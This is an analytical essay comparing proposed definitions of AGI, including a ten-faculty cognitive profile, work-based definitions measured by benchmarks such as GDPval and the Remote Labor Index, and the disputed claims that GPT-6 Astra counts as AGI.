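The two proposals can be combined. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks, which can be of any size, on which a system reaches a chosen standard. One system might reach the median of skilled adults on 90 percent of tasks but the 99th percentile on only 25 percent, while another reaches the median on 70 percent and the 99th percentile on 60 percent. The first is more general by the "competent" standard and the second by the "exceptional" one, so the standard must be set before the two can be ranked. The percentages also depend on an agreed list of tasks, which neither paper provides.

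### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Shane Legg, start to fill that gap. They organize the tests around ten mental faculties taken from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic, and two are composites that need several of the others to work together.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text |
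| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Concentrating on what matters without missing important changes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or teaching |
| Memory | Keeping track of information, including things to do later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching approach |
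| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions that work in a particular domain |
| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding other people and responding suitably |

The distinctions between some faculties are fine. A system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it has a memory problem. Speed is one of the ten abilities in the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would instead record it for every task. They list control of a body or robot under generation. This fits awkwardly with the 2023 principle that AGI need not do physical work, and it leaves unclear how a system without a body should score.

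Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Test the system.** Each task should target a particular ability and stay private, so that no system can have trained on it. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Every faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because the form of a question can raise or lower a score by itself.
2. **Test people.** A large sample does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. It should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States.
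3. **Draw the profile.** For each faculty, work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

Testers should report the uncertainty of each percentile, because the tasks may be badly made or may measure something other than the intended faculty, and a system may answer the same question differently each time. This variation can be large. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary tasks, the best models solved between 99.3 and 100 percent of the task families at least once in four tries, but no model solved more than 92.4 percent consistently. A system's percentile could therefore depend on whether testers count its best, average or worst attempt.

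### How the profile differs from the AGI Score

Burnell and colleagues give no total score, so a system cannot offset poor memory with high scores in other faculties. They say, however, that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Whether a system meets this standard therefore depends on how the list divides up the mind, as it does when a list is scored by its weakest ability. A full profile at least lets readers see improvement in the other nine faculties.

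The second disagreement is about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues bar some aids, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work, and the parts may not separate cleanly. Even if the parts could be separated, a score for the model without its tools would be a poor guide to the product people use. The human brain also has specialized parts, and we judge people by how those parts perform together.

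Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing whole systems has drawbacks. A model would seem to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, even though the model itself had not changed. And a system that searches the internet for a historical event may answer correctly without remembering anything. Their minimum safeguard is to give the people in the sample the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures search rather than memory. The comparison may also still be unfair, since a tool for running code is little use to someone who has never programmed.

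It seems better to decide about tools task by task, an option Morris and colleagues raised in 2023. Their example was a self-driving car. Whether it is safe enough depends on how it compares with a person whose car has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

The third difference is that the proposal measures a sample of people, which is its most valuable part and probably its most expensive. The AGI Score relies mostly on pass marks that its designers chose. With a real sample, anyone can check whether a task that looks easy is easy for people. The result still depends on whom the researchers recruit. If adults with an upper secondary education scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than adults in general, with the same spread, a system that matched the median adult would be at only the 38th percentile of the sample.

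The change of comparison group since 2023 has a much larger effect on specialist skills. A system that programs worse than most programmers is below "competent" at programming on the 2023 grid. The same system would outperform nearly everyone in a representative sample, because most people cannot program at all. Being above the median in 2026 is therefore different from being "competent" in 2023, and much easier for specialist skills.

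### Why the median on all ten is a high bar

One of the example profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is above the human median on all ten faculties. Very few people would have such a profile. If the faculties were independent, a person would have a 1 in 2 chance of being above the median on each one, and a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of being above it on all ten.

Human abilities are correlated, as Spearman noticed. Suppose a person's score on each of the ten faculties is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all ten, and a private part for that faculty. If these parts are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. A score is above the median when its sum is positive, so the person is above the median on all ten only if the shared part with its sign reversed is lower than every private part. The sign-reversed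 shared part and the ten private parts are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, and each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

The same model gives results for other correlations:

| Correlation between any two faculties | People above the median on all ten | Percentile of a typical person's weakest faculty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 7th |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 | 10th |
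| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 14th |
| 0.7 | 1 in 6 | 20th |

Nobody has measured how strongly these ten faculties correlate in people, so the figures are only illustrations. But they raise a problem for how Burnell and colleagues interpret their profiles. Burnell and colleagues describe a system below the median on even one faculty as having significant weaknesses that are likely to cause trouble in some real situations. If the correlation were 0.5, that description would fit ten out of every eleven adults. Their top profile, at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, would fit only about one adult in 100,000, so a sample of several thousand would probably include no one who matched it.

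A fairer comparison would set the system's weakest faculty against people's weakest faculties, as in the last column. With a correlation of 0.5, a system whose worst result was at the 14th percentile would be as well rounded as a typical adult. The stricter standard, a high score on everything, is reasonable if the machine is meant to stand in for whoever is suited to a job. People choose work that suits them and leave the rest to others, while an AGI is supposed to be able to do any of it. But this standard compares the machine with a whole population, so calling the result "human-level" is misleading.

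### What researchers have measured since

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with imaginary systems, and nobody appears to have published a complete ten-faculty profile of a real one. Many of the tests needed for such a profile did not exist. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they thought the gaps were largest. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, one of the top prizes announced on 1 June went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. Commenters complained that an AI had produced another winning entry.

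*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), a competitor's account, describes a planning test in which a model assigns employees to shifts. Software can calculate the best possible schedule, so the scoring is exact. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 out of 100 on small schedules and 53.8 on large ones, while GPT-5.4 fell from 97.7 to 31.2. These results show where planning starts to break down, but the test still has no scores from people, so nobody can convert 53.8 into a percentile. A typical adult might do much worse on a schedule of up to 3,360 slots.

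The nearest thing to a real profile is in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026). It adapts parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, an IQ test with established norms for human scores. Clinical psychologists marked the answers of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models generally scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles and spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th.

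Those models are now old, and the test covered only part of the ten faculties. For newer models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built harder tests and compared the models with one another instead of with people. One pair of tests presents the same algebra problems as written descriptions of balanced scales and as pictures of them. Successive models approached mastery of the written version but improved more slowly on the pictures. Since the mathematics is the same, the difference must come from how the models take in the problem or combine vision with reasoning.

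How models compare with people can vary even within one faculty. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial understanding, partly by asking how a movement would change a scene. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, with 94.2 percent against 87.2 on questions such as which object is closer. On simulated scenes, people beat all the base models, though they often answered as if nothing had moved. The comparison is only indicative, because people and models answered different sets of questions, and pooled human accuracy does not show a model's percentile among people. Even so, a single score for perception would depend heavily on the mix of real and simulated scenes.

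### Whether a weak faculty means failure at real tasks

Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties probably can't do some real-world tasks that most people can. For example, a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long projects, and one with little social understanding would probably deal with people badly. They acknowledge that researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

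Read loosely, the hypothesis is hard to disprove, because "some tasks" could mean very few. A good test of a faculty will also include things most people can do, so a system that fails the test badly nearly confirms the hypothesis. To be useful, the profile would have to predict which tasks outside the test a system will fail, and how badly.

That claim is harder to support, because machines can work around a weakness in ways people can't. A model with weak vision can often use a website by reading the page's code. Burnell and colleagues themselves point out that language models take in text directly, without having to see the letters. Weak vision would therefore matter a great deal for interpreting a photograph but hardly at all for reading a contract supplied as text.

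Vision provides some of the best evidence that a persistent weakness in one faculty can cause failures that strong reasoning cannot repair. In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason barely helped on the visual tasks, although it helped considerably on written ones. But these are short test questions. The researchers traced the errors to vision after the models had made them, and nobody used a profile to predict that a particular system would fail at a particular job.

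The same test also suggests that a system could fail even if none of its faculties is weak. Someone who gives the right answer nine times in ten may score well on average and still be a poor choice for checking prescriptions. Average scores for ten faculties would not show this unless the profile also included a measure of consistency. Burnell and colleagues do not expect profiles to replace trials of a system in the setting where people will use it.

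A proper test of the hypothesis would start with complete profiles of many systems released at about the same time. Otherwise general progress, which complicated Krakauer's analysis, could be mistaken for the effect of a particular faculty. Researchers would use only each system's profile to predict, in writing, which real tasks it would fail. They would then let the systems attempt the tasks with their usual tools and check whether the profiles predicted failure better than a single overall score did.

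Experiments that change one faculty at a time would be even more convincing. If researchers switch off a system's long-term memory, it should get worse at following a client's preferences over several weeks but not at proving a theorem. If it still serves the client just as well, it has some other way of doing the job that the memory test missed. If a system scored above the median on all ten faculties but still failed at work most people can do, its profile would be missing something important.

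## Definitions by the work a system can do

Some people define AGI directly by the work a system can do, since a profile of its mental faculties is useful only if it predicts what the system can do. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed in AI Magazine that the field replace the Turing test with an "employment test". He argued that machines with human-level intelligence could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He meant all kinds of work, and the sample jobs in his lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes his test as even more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", which a robot passes by enrolling at a university, taking classes as people do and earning a degree.

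Nilsson wanted engineers to pass the test by building general-purpose, "educable" systems rather than a separate program for each job. These systems would start with limited abilities and be able to learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. This requirement brings his test close to Byrnes's account. A thousand separate programs might do the same work as one educable system, but somebody would have to write another program whenever a new kind of job appeared.

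The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't require the systems to be teachable, and the plural "systems" even allows for a collection of specialized systems, which Nilsson wanted to rule out.

### What the charter leaves open

The charter does not specify whether physical work counts, or whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs, hours or wages. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do physical work for $30,000 a year, 25 are clerks on $50,000 and 15 are professionals on $150,000. A system that outperforms only the clerks and professionals can do 40 percent of the jobs, which pay 66 percent of the wages. It is an AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

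The natural human comparison is with people who do each job for a living. Like the "skilled adults" of Google DeepMind's 2023 levels, they set a standard that no individual could meet in every job. "Outperform" is also a higher standard than "match". Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, cite a test in which graders compared work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with work by human professionals. The graders preferred the model's work in 50 percent of cases and called a tie in another 21 percent. The model therefore did at least as well as the professionals on most tasks, but outperformed them on only half.

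Even with a rule for counting tasks, nobody has tested AI systems on most work. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, matched 29 benchmarks to official descriptions of American jobs. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions.

A system might do excellent work when a manager divides up the job and explains each part, but fail if it has to work out what the job is. The charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how much of this help is allowed.

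### The case for defining AGI by work

Work is easy to observe. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether a client accepted a floor plan. The tester does not need to know whether the system has a separate faculty of memory, or whether keeping a file of notes counts as remembering. The client will accept the result if the notes work well enough, and the work will be worse if they don't.

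This kind of definition also measures something that matters to nearly everyone, because most adults depend on wages. The survey definitions of HLMI share this advantage.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval* that the employment and growth figures economists already use to track the effects of AI arrive late. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because laws and working habits had to change first. Testing a system on samples of real work can reveal its abilities before companies adopt it.

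### Two ways to measure it

GDPval is OpenAI's own attempt. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents it as part of the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Patwardhan and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, and within them chose 44 high-earning occupations whose work is mostly digital. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.
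2. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, each with a finished example. In one task, for instance, an account manager has to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment.
3. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the human's work with the model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

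For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, along with the original briefs and files. The final set has 240 projects worth about $144,000. Three evaluators decide by majority whether each AI attempt is at least as good as the freelancer's version and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

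| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in 2025 paper | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score by mid-2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

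The GDPval scores count both wins and ties. The later figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 still ranked first on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in late July 2026.

Both percentages compare a model's work with a human's, rather than measuring the share of tasks the model does correctly. If two equally good professionals did every GDPval task and the graders never called a tie, each would win about half the time. GPT-5.5 may therefore have done acceptable work in the 15 percent of comparisons it lost. A second freelancer given the Remote Labor Index briefs would presumably also score below 100 percent.

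Better harnesses may explain some of the rise in the automation rate. The first agents had an hour for each project, while those in the latest round had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models, because it costs more to run.

### Why one model scores 85 percent and 6 percent

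GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Earlier models showed a similar gap, which Brand and Burnham attribute to those projects taking people longer and to models being weaker at visual and audio work than at text.

Later evidence counts against the first explanation. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a person, the models did no worse on the longer ones. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

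The type of output probably matters more. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Projects like this are common in the Remote Labor Index, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect the work in a web browser. The index excludes back-end programming, for example, and anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval includes more research and writing.

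The two scores are therefore compatible, but they give very different impressions of how close GPT-5.5 is to the charter's definition. Suppose all digital work resembled one test or the other, and GPT-5.5 did as well on that work as on the test it resembled. It would match or beat professionals on more than half of all digital work only if at least 56 percent of the work resembled GDPval, and nobody knows the real proportion.

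Researchers also disagree about which work a test should sample. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue against choosing tasks by share of GDP, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most. Their test covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent. This sample may be right for an investor, but the charter's definition concerns most work, including the industries the test leaves out.

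### Tasks and jobs

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the system receives a complete brief and must produce a finished product. Employees usually have to find out what their manager wants, locate the right files, and change their approach when somebody objects. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions contained less context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as programmers already do.

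Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, has since tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) then tested six models, including newer versions of both, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch is a single organization with unusual work, so the result may not hold for other offices, but it does show that a model can do much of what a job requires without meeting the employer's standard for hiring.

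This gap is more a problem for the tests than for the charter's definition. "Highly autonomous" presumably requires a system to do the parts of a job that GDPval leaves out, so a better test would include them. Such a test would be slow, expensive, and hard to run the same way at different companies.

### Valuable work changes

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist known for his work on AI and games, objects that the set of valuable tasks changes with technology, so machines of the past would already have qualified as AGI. For example, in a country where most people worked on farms two centuries ago, much of the valuable work was ploughing, reaping and threshing, which tractors and harvesters do better than people.

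A defender of the charter can answer that a tractor is not highly autonomous because it needs a driver. But a fleet of modern driverless farm machines, sent back to that country, might do most of its valuable work without supervision, even though the machines could not write a letter. If the definition means the work of whatever economy the machines are in, the fleet would be an AGI there but not in the economy it came from.

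When machines take over a task, its price usually falls and people move to other work. If "economically valuable work" always means what people are currently paid to do, AI could keep automating jobs for decades without ever outperforming humans at most of that work. Forecasts can avoid this problem by specifying a year, as in "most of the work that people did for pay in 2018." That definition stays fixed as the economy changes, although it gradually becomes less relevant. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was already shifting and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills.

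Mazeika and colleagues reply that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have many of the general mental skills that people have, and so could learn new jobs as they appeared. They contrast it with the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the jobs those people retrained for. Their argument is plausible, but they add the condition that the AI must not have "overfitted", meaning learned the current jobs too narrowly to cope with others. Researchers could check this by giving a system work of a kind that did not exist when its training ended. Nilsson's test already includes that check because it requires a system that people can teach, so the driverless farm machines would fail it whatever jobs existed at the time.

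### Profit as a stand-in for work

Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions because a narrow product can earn billions. This is a strong objection to using revenue or profit as the measure, but it does not refute OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to be good at most work, however much money it makes.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by the profits it could generate. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for access to its technology. That access was to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an agreement the companies had made the year before, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had developed systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. A narrow product could in principle reach that figure, and a fully general system would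 fall short of it if its makers gave it away.

In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A narrow product could meet a profit threshold by selling well, but a panel can refuse to call it an AGI. The panel's members would still have to decide which work counts, whom to compare the system with, and how much help it may have. The companies may have changed the terms again since the announcement. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

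## Do the definitions disagree about the same model?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days two industry leaders had announced that AGI was here. Other people looked at the same model and test results and disagreed. Some of them used a different definition, but much of the dispute was about things nobody had measured.

### The announcements

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler).

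He was right about the contract. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, and Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, whether or not anyone declares AGI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). Shortly before Astra's release, he described the term as extremely vague and nearly dismissed it as an irrelevant marketing term, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026).

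On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, and mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He had said much the same in March, when he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that the September post omits that benchmark, and quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who says such a company remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees one. In August Huang had called the milestone senseless, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes.

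Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang plainly does, which is a good reason not to take his word for it, but that doesn't affect whether he is right. The complaint about definitions is more serious, because nobody can check the claim without a definition. Marcus did take the model itself seriously. In a first reaction that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that multiple reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance".

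### What the second harness added

The result that impressed people most was on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, confirms both published scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to play, but between requests the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record of a long game so that the model can keep using it.

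The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The fuller results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort setting, Astra scored 36 to 81 points higher in the second harness than in the standard one. The second harness also cost less at every setting (about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort), so extra computation does not explain the higher scores. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest. Its main trouble in the standard harness was therefore probably losing track of what it had already worked out. A person who kept forgetting the game and had only her notes would have the same trouble.

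Astra's notes were unusually good. It made up a compact shorthand, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. The notes helped it in games that nobody had taught it, which is some evidence against Byrnes's argument that notes cannot help a model with fixed weights. But the rules of a small game are simpler than linear algebra, and Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had only its notes, so Byrnes could fairly say that nobody has yet run his experiment.

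ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed it, a stricter standard than the typical player because it excludes everyone who got stuck. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than this baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and acknowledges that they did not. By late November several other models had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The best OpenAI model in July had scored 7.78%.

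### Which of the two scores to count

ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on, one from the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other to show what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That is hard to reconcile with its own definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can", because the people who set the baseline remembered the game from one move to the next.

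Most of the definitions in this dispute favour the higher score:

- **Byrnes's account** counts help against a system only when the help supplies understanding the system lacks. The second harness gives Astra nothing except its own earlier reasoning.
- **Chollet's measure** asks how much experience a system needs. A harness that throws part of the experience away makes the system look like a slower learner than it is. The answer would be different if the harness contained knowledge of the games.
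- **Google DeepMind's profile** tests the whole system, built-in tools included.
- **OpenAI's charter** is about work, and an employer would use whichever version works better.

The AGI Score is the exception. Hendrycks and colleagues might well class a long preserved record as a contortion, but the most closely related item on their list is worth a single point, so that judgment would barely change the score.

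The essay on Huxiu proposes plotting a model's scores across many harnesses instead of looking for one correct number. It borrows the idea from biology, where a norm of reaction is the range of forms that the same genes produce in different surroundings. A buyer would learn more from this than from either headline figure, though someone would still have to decide which harnesses are realistic.

### Five verdicts

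No definition treats a score on puzzles as sufficient, so each needs other evidence about Astra.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what it was never taught (Byrnes) | Met in its short form; the longer form is unmeasured | New games, old open problems in mathematics |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as people (Chollet) | Unmeasured outside puzzles | Fewer moves than people on 96% of levels |
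| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly unmet | No published score; what it learns does not last |
| Above the human median on ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Unmeasured | No published profile |
| Outperforms people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Unmeasured; partial tests suggest unmet | 65% of the marks on Epoch AI's office work |

The case for the first verdict rests mostly on mathematics. OpenAI tested an internal version of Astra on problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and published solutions to ten of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, and that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Its success rate is therefore unknown. But the model could not have learned the ten answers from people, so the objection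 that it was only remembering, which Byrnes raised against programming tests, is much weaker here.

Byrnes's longer definition requires more, including founding companies autonomously, and no controlled test of Astra covers that. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop managed by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The article appeared a week after Astra's release, so earlier models must have made nearly all of those decisions. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Few people, however, could do what Astra did on the ten problems.

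The verdict on learning efficiency is "unmeasured" partly because ARC Prize's definition covers any human skill, while the test covers only games. The verdict also depends on what Astra knew at the start. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first. In Chollet's formula, that reading counts as prior knowledge and lowers the score, but a count of moves doesn't take it into account.

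Nobody has published a grade for Astra on the ten-ability list, but it would probably fail the items on long-term memory. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article by the consultancy Forrester, observes that Astra's learning in the ARC games "dies with the run". Astra might do better on hallucination, where the list allows fewer than 5 percent false answers. OpenAI's launch post gave a rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent later the same day, then 4.2 percent again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Whatever the reason for these changes, they are grounds for having someone other than OpenAI do the grading.

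The evidence about work is mixed and hard to interpret. 吴 lists scores of 97.6 percent on very difficult mathematics, 59.3 percent on complex professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam) and 41.4 percent on office procedures (AutomationBench), and concludes that Astra still often fails where goals are vague and procedures long. That may be so, but none of these figures measures how well a professional would do on the same tasks, a comparison that the definition in OpenAI's charter requires. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney nevertheless told Information Age that OpenAI's own definition exposes "serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. She is right at least that OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the charter's definition.

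The clearest conflict in the table is between Byrnes's short definition and the ten-ability list. Both require a system to work out something new, but the list also requires it to remember what it worked out two days later. Better tests would not remove this disagreement, but the other three verdicts could change once someone takes the measurements.

### Whether the model succeeds every time

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Two months later, *Humanity's First Exam* reported results on questions of roughly that kind. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

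The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. The single-try score is the average share of correct answers. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each question in a family four times. The best five models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure. GPT-6 Astra fell from 96.8 to 83.4 percent. It also failed about 2 percent of the questions even with four attempts at each, so Walsh's prediction probably still holds.

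Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Someone who tries a model once and sees it succeed cannot notice the second kind of failure. Such inconsistency can severely limit longer work. According to Huxiu, the length of task that Astra could handle alone dropped from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50 to 80 percent.

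These results are a strong argument against leaving GPT-6 Astra unsupervised where every answer has to be right, but a weaker argument that it falls short of human level, because people make mistakes too. Human raters, working without calculators or other tools, answered only one question from each family and got 90.8 percent right. If their mistakes were random slips and the other questions were equally hard, a person would get all sixteen right in only about 21 percent of families. If every mistake came from a lasting blind spot, the figure could be as high as 90.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra falls within that range, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is above it, with all sixteen right in 92.4 percent of families.

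The selection of questions complicates the comparison between models and people. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which puts the models at a disadvantage. They also dropped a family of questions if fewer than three of the four raters had solved its first question, which raises the human score. Before that step, the raters' accuracy was 80.3 percent.

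People and models also do worst on different kinds of questions. On the original, larger set of questions, people were most accurate on visual questions (84 percent) and least accurate on mathematics and following rules (76 percent). On the final set, the models scored 98 percent on mathematics and following rules and 83 percent on vision. A model could therefore meet a definition based on overall reliability but fail one that compares each faculty separately. None of the five definitions in the table specifies how consistent a system has to be, although Burnell and colleagues would report how much its answers vary.

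### The charge of moving the goalposts

Some people thought AGI had arrived long before Astra. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig predicted that people would one day recognize the language models of the time as the first true examples of AGI, much as they now recognize ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could be programmed for almost anything.

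Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a similar case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February. According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, they assess evidence in three tiers. The first covers what it takes to pass a Turing test, such as adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, including gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries. They judge that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is too much to ask because hardly any humans reach it. They accuse sceptics of always predicting failure "just beyond current achievements", which they call dogmatic.

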